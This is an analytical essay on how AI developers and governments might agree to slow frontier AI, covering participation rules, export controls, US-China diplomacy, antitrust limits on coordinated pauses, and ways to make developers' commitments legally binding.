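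Most AI proposals have required every relevant company to take part. The San Francisco protesters wanted each chief executive to stop if all the others did, and Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals lapses if one close competitor is careless. A more workable rule might require participation from the companies with 90% of frontier computing power, plus every company within six months of the leader. The second condition matters because a company's ability to take the lead during a pause depends more on its distance from the frontier than on its size.

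The threshold should also continue to apply after the deal starts. Kyoto's drafters set a threshold for starting the treaty but none for keeping it going, and the other parties remained bound when Canada withdrew in 2011. AI developers would probably want the right to resume if an outsider came within, say, three months of them. The naval powers had France and Italy in mind when they wrote such a term into their 1930 treaty.

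A participation rule threatens to drop the whole deal if too few developers sign, and this threat is partly a bluff. If four developers have signed and the fifth refuses for good, the four may be tempted to lower the threshold and go ahead, so the fifth can wait for them to do it. In the example, the four are tempted to do this when a deal among them is worth 1 to each member, but they would abandon the deal if a racing outsider made it worth −1. The threat is therefore more believable in AI than in trade, though it helps little if the fifth developer does not fear a race.

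### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol combined its participation rule with trade penalties. From 1990 its members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries and restricted imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty therefore lost customers and suppliers each time another country joined. Countries that met the treaty's limits without joining could escape the penalties.

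Members gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every country in the world ratified. The effect of the penalties is hard to separate from that of the money. The treaty also benefited from substitutes that chemical companies were developing, which did the same job at a modest cost. An AI deal would lack this advantage, because a developer that gives up a more capable model has nothing comparable to sell instead.

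In the first version of the five-developer example, the lone outsider gets 4 and could get 2 by joining. Joining becomes its better option if it faces a penalty of more than 2 for staying out, or if there is a members-only benefit worth more than 2. The benefit also helps the members when an outsider takes business from them. A benefit of 2.5 would raise each of the four members' payoffs from −1 to 1.5, so they can keep their deal going while they wait for the fifth developer. A penalty helps them in this way only if it slows the outsider down.

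The most effective penalty for AI developers outside the deal would be to deny them computing power. All frontier developers need large numbers of advanced chips, and few companies make them or rent them out on that scale. Governments could forbid those companies to supply outsiders, and could refuse to buy the outsiders' products. Members might benefit from joint safety research, early warnings of attacks and first claim on new chips.

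Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to penalise. Once such a model is out, it stays just as available even if its developer loses every hosting contract. Customs officials and customers also could not easily tell which model a foreign online service was running. The ozone negotiators had a similar problem with goods such as circuit boards that factories had cleaned with the banned chemicals. The finished boards contained none of the chemicals, and the members decided that restricting them was impractical.

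A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so members would have to act before release, while the developer still needed thousands of chips in one place. They could also ask open-weight developers for a different concession, such as a longer wait before release.

Sources disagree about how many outsiders there would be. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) objects that thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups are working on AI, and that no global pause could cover them all. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay, counts only about two dozen organisations at the frontier in the United States and China combined. Most of the thousands could not train a frontier model today, so the smaller figure is the better guide for a deal that starts soon.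 But better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so a deal that began with two dozen parties would gradually need more. The essay itself argues that the chance to write rules is closing.

### How much time a lead buys

China is the most important possible outsider to an American deal. Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead follows from arithmetic. Suppose American developers are ahead by six months of full-speed progress. If they slow to half speed and Chinese developers do not slow down, the lead lasts 12 months. In that time the Americans make six months of progress, so their work is delayed by six months. If they stop completely, the lead lasts six months and the delay is again six months, because any slowdown that uses up the lead causes a delay equal to it.

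Export controls change this result by slowing the follower. Let *L* be the lead, *p* the American pace and *r* the Chinese pace, both as fractions of full speed. The lead runs out after *L*/(*r* − *p*) months, which allows a delay of

*L*(1 − *p*)/(*r* − *p*).

If controls hold China to 75% of full speed, slowing to half speed gives the Americans a delay of 12 months. Stopping completely gives them only eight, because China catches up sooner. If they slow only to 75%, China never catches up while the controls work.

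This is why Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking cooperation with China. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise describes computing power as the democracies' main advantage and warns against helping China catch up. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best chip that Chinese buyers could license in November was Nvidia's second-tier H200. That month the United States restricted their use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

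Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months. If that is right, a slowdown by the democracies alone would be too short to provide that time, unless export controls hold China back considerably or China slows down as well.

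Lifland thinks even two years would fall well short. He expects the world to need many years of slowdown before anyone knows with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and he concludes that this probably requires an international deal. At 75% of full speed, a five-year delay takes 20 years to build up, and export controls would have to work throughout. Lifland complains that Amodei's November essay barely mentions international coordination and seems to imply that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small.

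Amodei and Lifland both want the United States to seek a deal with China, and to avoid falling behind if there is none. They differ mainly on how much time safety research needs. A deal would be a valuable addition to a domestic slowdown if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, the slowdown is mostly useful for getting the deal.

### The case for signing nothing

Sceptics such as David Sacks answer that any slowdown lets adversaries who don't share those qualms catch up. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

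The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, extends this argument to slowdowns that China promises to match. Writing before a summit between Trump and Xi, it advised the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. It argues that an honest country could lose if its rival openly leaves the deal after the others have spent years planning around the limits, as Japan left the naval treaties, or if the rival stays in and cheats, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. R Street also argues that both are easy in AI because outsiders cannot tell a research programme that obeys a treaty from one that breaks it. It would settle for crisis channels and voluntary norms, and it worries that friendly talks will drift into binding limits.

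R Street's naval example does not support its conclusion well. Japan left the treaties and still lost the building race, because American shipyards could outbuild it many times over. In 1940 Congress approved expanding the navy by about 70%. But the United States had years to respond, and an AI developer might have only months, so R Street's conclusion could still be right for AI.

Its other premise is only partly true, because inspectors would have a much better chance of finding a secret cluster of 100,000 chips than a secret algorithm. R Street also says little about what happens without a deal. A country that signs nothing and keeps its lead is reasonably safe if the main danger is that China gets ahead, but if the main danger is that some developer loses control of its AI, the United States could win the race and still suffer the disaster. The advice to sign nothing is therefore much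 easier to accept for someone who thinks the danger of losing control is small.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the two governments have roughly followed R Street's advice. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Five days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

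The Chinese State Council, as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), confirmed both in almost the same words, but wrote "AI" where the Americans wrote "SI", for super intelligence. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that neither side has explained which incidents are serious enough to report or what a report should contain. The channel restrains nobody, but it could be useful to a later deal because a government that suspected a breach could ask about it before retaliating.

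In November Bessent described a dialogue in which the two sides would also compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). This is close to the parallel action that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States announced the tighter chip restrictions. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both sides favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

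### What China might want in return

In the published terms of these summits, neither country promises to slow down if the other does. Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control, which concerns safety more than speed. Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024, including leading figures from both countries, came closer to the American proposals. According to China Focus, one of their red lines was that no AI system should iterate on itself without explicit human approval. This resembles Amodei's proposed limit on self-improvement, but the scientists could not commit their governments to it.

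Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay were hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while calling for chip restrictions to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

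These complaints are not wrong just because they are self-interested. Export controls give the United States more time if there is no deal, but they also make it harder to persuade China to accept one. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, as an equal slowdown would. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal.

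A threat of this kind might bring China into negotiations, but China would have reason to abandon the deal once the pressure lifted, as Appleton expects to happen with the 2025 trade deals. The United States could instead offer to relax its export controls in return for verified restraint, much as Roosevelt's negotiators offered to cut existing duties. But it cannot take back chips it has delivered, so it would have to release them in instalments. China may also not want the chips enough to accept. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 while they tried to build their own chips, although he thought they were many years behind.

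Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if the two countries agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. The brakes are the hard part, because no court could enforce them against either country.

### A treaty that covers countries outside it

One of the deals that Lifland would have the United States negotiate, which he calls Plan S, already exists as a draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone.

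It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need monitoring. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in facilities open to inspection. People could keep using existing models.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other countries could join. In practice, the participation threshold is these two countries. This makes sense if almost everyone else depends on them and their allies for advanced chips, but it also lets either of the two veto the project.

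If there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. These measures apply whether or not the country has joined the agreement.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a country that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and help the others remove or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. Members answer a breach with force against the offender. Under an ordinary reciprocity clause they would resume their own development, but Scher and colleagues rule this out because it would restart the race they want to prevent.

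Such threats are most believable against a country with few chips and no nuclear weapons. They are much less believable against the United States or China, because attacking either country's data centres could start a nuclear war. The draft might therefore stop a small outsider from overtaking two large members, but it still depends on both large members preferring restraint.

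## Whether the law allows such deals and can bind the parties

The United States and China could agree to slow AI development without a court's permission. Two American companies that made the same agreement might violate American antitrust law, which bans most agreements between competitors to supply less. Even if their deal were lawful, each company would need a reason to believe that the other could not withdraw.

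### Agreements to supply less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, usually including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn such agreements without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks like a limit on output, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

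A court might apply the rule of reason instead, but safety would still be a difficult defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low-priced engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had decided that competition serves the public and an industry could not overrule that decision. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not their customers.

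Few company lawyers would want to test such a deal in court, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month could show that a slowdown had made a year of service worth 5% less, their losses would be $600 million and the companies would owe them $1.8 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials approve of the deal.

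Judges have some reason to be suspicious of such deals. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on smog to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing that none would install new devices before the others. The companies settled. A pact to slow AI would be meant to protect the public, but it would take much the same form, with competitors agreeing not to move ahead of one another.

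European law is no more permissive. The EU treaties specifically ban agreements that limit "technical development", unless they bring progress that benefits consumers and contain no unnecessary restrictions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's top antitrust enforcer thinks rivalry between AI companies makes the technology safer. A pact with an American waiver might therefore still be open to legal challenge in Europe.

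### Holding back without an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company may slow down alone, even if it does so because it expects its rivals to follow. Similarly, two petrol stations on the same corner may legally match each other's prices every morning. In 2007 the Supreme Court confirmed that such parallel conduct is not enough by itself to support a lawsuit. The silent matching in the repeated game is therefore mostly lawful.

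Saying "I will if you will" is riskier because it is an offer. In 1982 the president of American Airlines phoned the head of Braniff, a rival airline, and told him to raise his fares by 20%, promising to raise American's the next morning. Braniff's chief refused and gave the government a recording of the call. Although the two never agreed, an appeals court ruled that the offer itself could be an illegal attempt to monopolise.

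Making the offer in public does not necessarily make it legal. In 2004 Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told analysts on an open conference call that it would stop undercutting its rival for the rival's customers, but would resume the price war if the rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. This was a reciprocity clause, with a concession, a condition and a response. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called it an invitation to collude and in 2006 obtained an order barring Valassis from repeating it. The FTC can act against such offers even if nobody accepts them.

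Felstead quotes an essay in which Anthropic discusses a pause and says "we expect that we would slow down" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. This is close in form to what Valassis said, though its purpose is very different. Anthropic was also calling for public institutions to manage a pause, which helps legally because companies may jointly ask the government for almost any law, including one that reduces competition. But a judge could infer from quite little evidence that other developers had accepted Anthropic's proposal. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had all received the same letter from a cinema chain, knew that the others had received it, and then did what it asked.

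Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and high if the companies sign a pact. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

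The law gives developers a reason to write weaker clauses, because the commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause more likely to last are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that there was an agreement.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed on September 12, the day of the essay and the replies to it, to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription. They cite the July statement by AI company employees as earlier evidence.

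The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to replacing each company's responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". Their position fairly summarizes existing law, under which most of the reciprocity clauses that developers might want would be unlawful.

It is less clear that the companies made any agreement. When Elon Musk said "Dario is right," he agreed with an opinion but did not promise to do anything. Altman made the only specific promise that day, on embedded evaluators, who do not limit output. The subscribers would also have to show that they received less for their money. No court appears to have ruled by early December. Even a weak case, however, may lead company lawyers to delete the sentences explaining what a rival could gain by holding back.

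### A waiver, guidance or neither

Amodei's essay anticipated this problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" that officials would not have to join. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. These positions are compatible, because companies can admit evaluators and share safety methods with little legal risk, whereas an agreement to limit the pace of development might be illegal per se.

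The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Under a 1984 law, for example, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust lawsuit over it, instead of three times as much. That would suit a shared laboratory for safety research, but it fits badly with a pact to do less research.

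Federal officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption at one stage of this year's negotiations. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

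In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a panel of antitrust experts' answers to its questions about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting officials offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefit, because many other social goals could then be used to justify such harm. The agencies are already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and could add guidance on slowdowns there.

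A business review letter tells companies what the Justice Department intends to do, but as the subscribers' suit shows, it does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Such a letter might be enough for conversations about safety, but for a real slowdown the companies would probably need legislation from Congress.

### What makes a promise hard to break

Even if the law permits a deal, the deal must also bind the parties. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) describes how Anthropic dropped its binding promise to halt. The company could do this because nobody outside it had to agree. A developer that wants its rivals to rely on its promise has to give someone else power over whether it keeps that promise.

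| Where the promise is | Who can enforce it | How the company can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Rewrite the policy |
| A contract with a rival | The rival, if the contract is lawful | Pay damages |
| A deposit held by a third party | Whoever holds the money | Lose the deposit |
| The company's charter | Mainly shareholders | Win votes of the board and shareholders |
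| A rule requiring trustees' approval | The trustees | Persuade the trustees |
| A securities filing | Investors and regulators | Disclose a change of plan |
| A framework under California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Amend it, or pay a fine |
| A federal statute | The government | Persuade Congress |

A contract between rivals raises the antitrust problem again, since courts generally refuse to enforce an illegal bargain. A developer can avoid this by contracting with a non-competitor. Suppose Anthropic deposited money with a charity, which would keep it if an auditor found that Anthropic had broken its 14-day wait. If breaking the wait were worth $10 billion to Anthropic, and the auditor had an even chance of noticing, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion. Anthropic could afford that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion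 on hand in October.

A charter is harder to change than a policy but usually much vaguer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This protects directors who choose restraint but does little to require it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests. A specific rule in the charter, such as a 60-day wait, would bind the company more tightly.

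Anthropic's trustees could guard such a charter rule. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees and generally elects most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as insulated from financial interest in the company. After the share sale, a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Managers would therefore normally need the support of both the founders and the directors elected by the Trust to weaken the rule. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The trustees' duty is also to Anthropic's mission, so a rival that had kept its side of a deal could not make them act.

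Securities law instead punishes companies that mislead investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would adopt embedded evaluators on its own but would pace frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Five weeks later it announced the 14-day wait and the training delay without a promise from any rival. A company may change its plans as long as it did not lie about them. Securities law also gives the right to sue to investors, who would often profit if a pause ended early.

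### California's SB 53

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which comes closer to making companies keep their commitments. It applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They may not make false statements about their compliance or punish employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

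That sum is small for a frontier developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The embarrassment of a state lawsuit may deter a company more than the fine would.

A developer can also amend its framework, and it has up to 30 days after making a significant change to publish the change and its reasons. A rival might therefore not learn that a promise had ended until a month later. Under the 1934 trade act, by contrast, a partner ending an agreement gave notice beforehand. California could make its law much more useful for matched concessions by requiring notice, perhaps 90 days, before a company weakens a safeguard.

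SB 53 may not cover the most relevant promises. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its conditional promises to match rivals, as a voluntary document. If Anthropic moved those promises into the legal framework, California could fine it for failing to match a careful competitor, but the state would first have to prove that the competitor was careful.

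### The White House accord and proposed laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes no penalty for breaking it, and because its commitments are voluntary, a court could not order a company to carry them out. The FTC might have some power to act, since it can pursue companies that deceive consumers. It has long done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. But it would have to show that consumers had been misled in a way that mattered to them, which is difficult when the promise is to hire an auditor.

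The president's involvement would not make an added slowdown legal either. Oil companies that ran a scheme to prop up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that government officials had known of it and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such approval gave them no immunity, because they had not used the formal procedure that Congress had set out.

A statute could solve both problems. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain capability level, Felstead notes, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy, and no company could rewrite the rule. Amodei has moved in this direction during 2026. In June he asked for mandatory federal testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he also wanted the waiting period and a broader power to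 pace development.

He also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability lets injured people hold companies to a standard of care, but it doesn't work after a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

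A federal law would not bind China, so Congress might want to include a reciprocity clause. It could pass a 90-day waiting period that takes effect only once the president finds that China has adopted an equivalent. The Supreme Court allowed this type of law in 1892, when it upheld the president's power to restore duties under the Tariff Act of 1890. The Court held that Congress may make a law depend on a fact that the president determines. But a president who disliked the waiting period could decline to find that China had matched it. Congress could instead start the waiting period immediately and let the president suspend it if China had not adopted an equivalent within a year.

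None of this is close to becoming law. Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation in September, and even if Congress passed a law, a later Congress could repeal it.

### Who would defend restraint

The 1934 trade act survived repeal partly because exporters stood to lose foreign markets if Congress raised tariffs again. A pacing law would need a similar group, one that gains something specific from continued restraint and would notice at once if it ended. The general public does not fit this role well, because everyone benefits from a lower risk of disaster but nobody gets a larger share of that benefit by lobbying for it.

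Several organised groups would oppose a slowdown. The subscribers' suit shows that some customers already regard one as a loss. Investors may soon join them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company warns that it could lose to rivals if that plan fails. The founders' votes protect managers from pressure by outside shareholders, but founders and employees own shares too.

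The leading developers have money and access to Congress, and they might use both to defend a waiting period, because equal delays preserve a lead. However, their support would last only while they were ahead, and it would confirm the suspicion that the rules exist to keep competitors out.

Auditors are a more promising group. In the 1930s, Congress required public companies to have their accounts audited, which gave American accountants a large and permanent market. The six signatories of the accord are now hiring auditors. If a law let developers use a new model only after an auditor had signed off, firms such as Accenture would earn fees for as long as the rule lasted. They would lobby to keep the inspections, but probably not for longer waits, because their clients, the developers, would want shorter ones.

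Nvidia may be the closest counterpart to the exporters of 1934. If the United States relaxed its chip controls in return for verified Chinese restraint, Nvidia would gain sales in China that it would lose if either government withdrew from the deal. This would work only if Chinese companies wanted the chips and the deal did not reduce Nvidia's sales at home by more than it added abroad. A limit on the use of chips for research might meet the second condition, but a limit on the number of chips probably would not.

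Such support would also have to form faster than it did among exporters in the 1930s, because a pacing law might have to survive its first serious challenge within months, when a company it covers has a new model ready and is waiting to use it.
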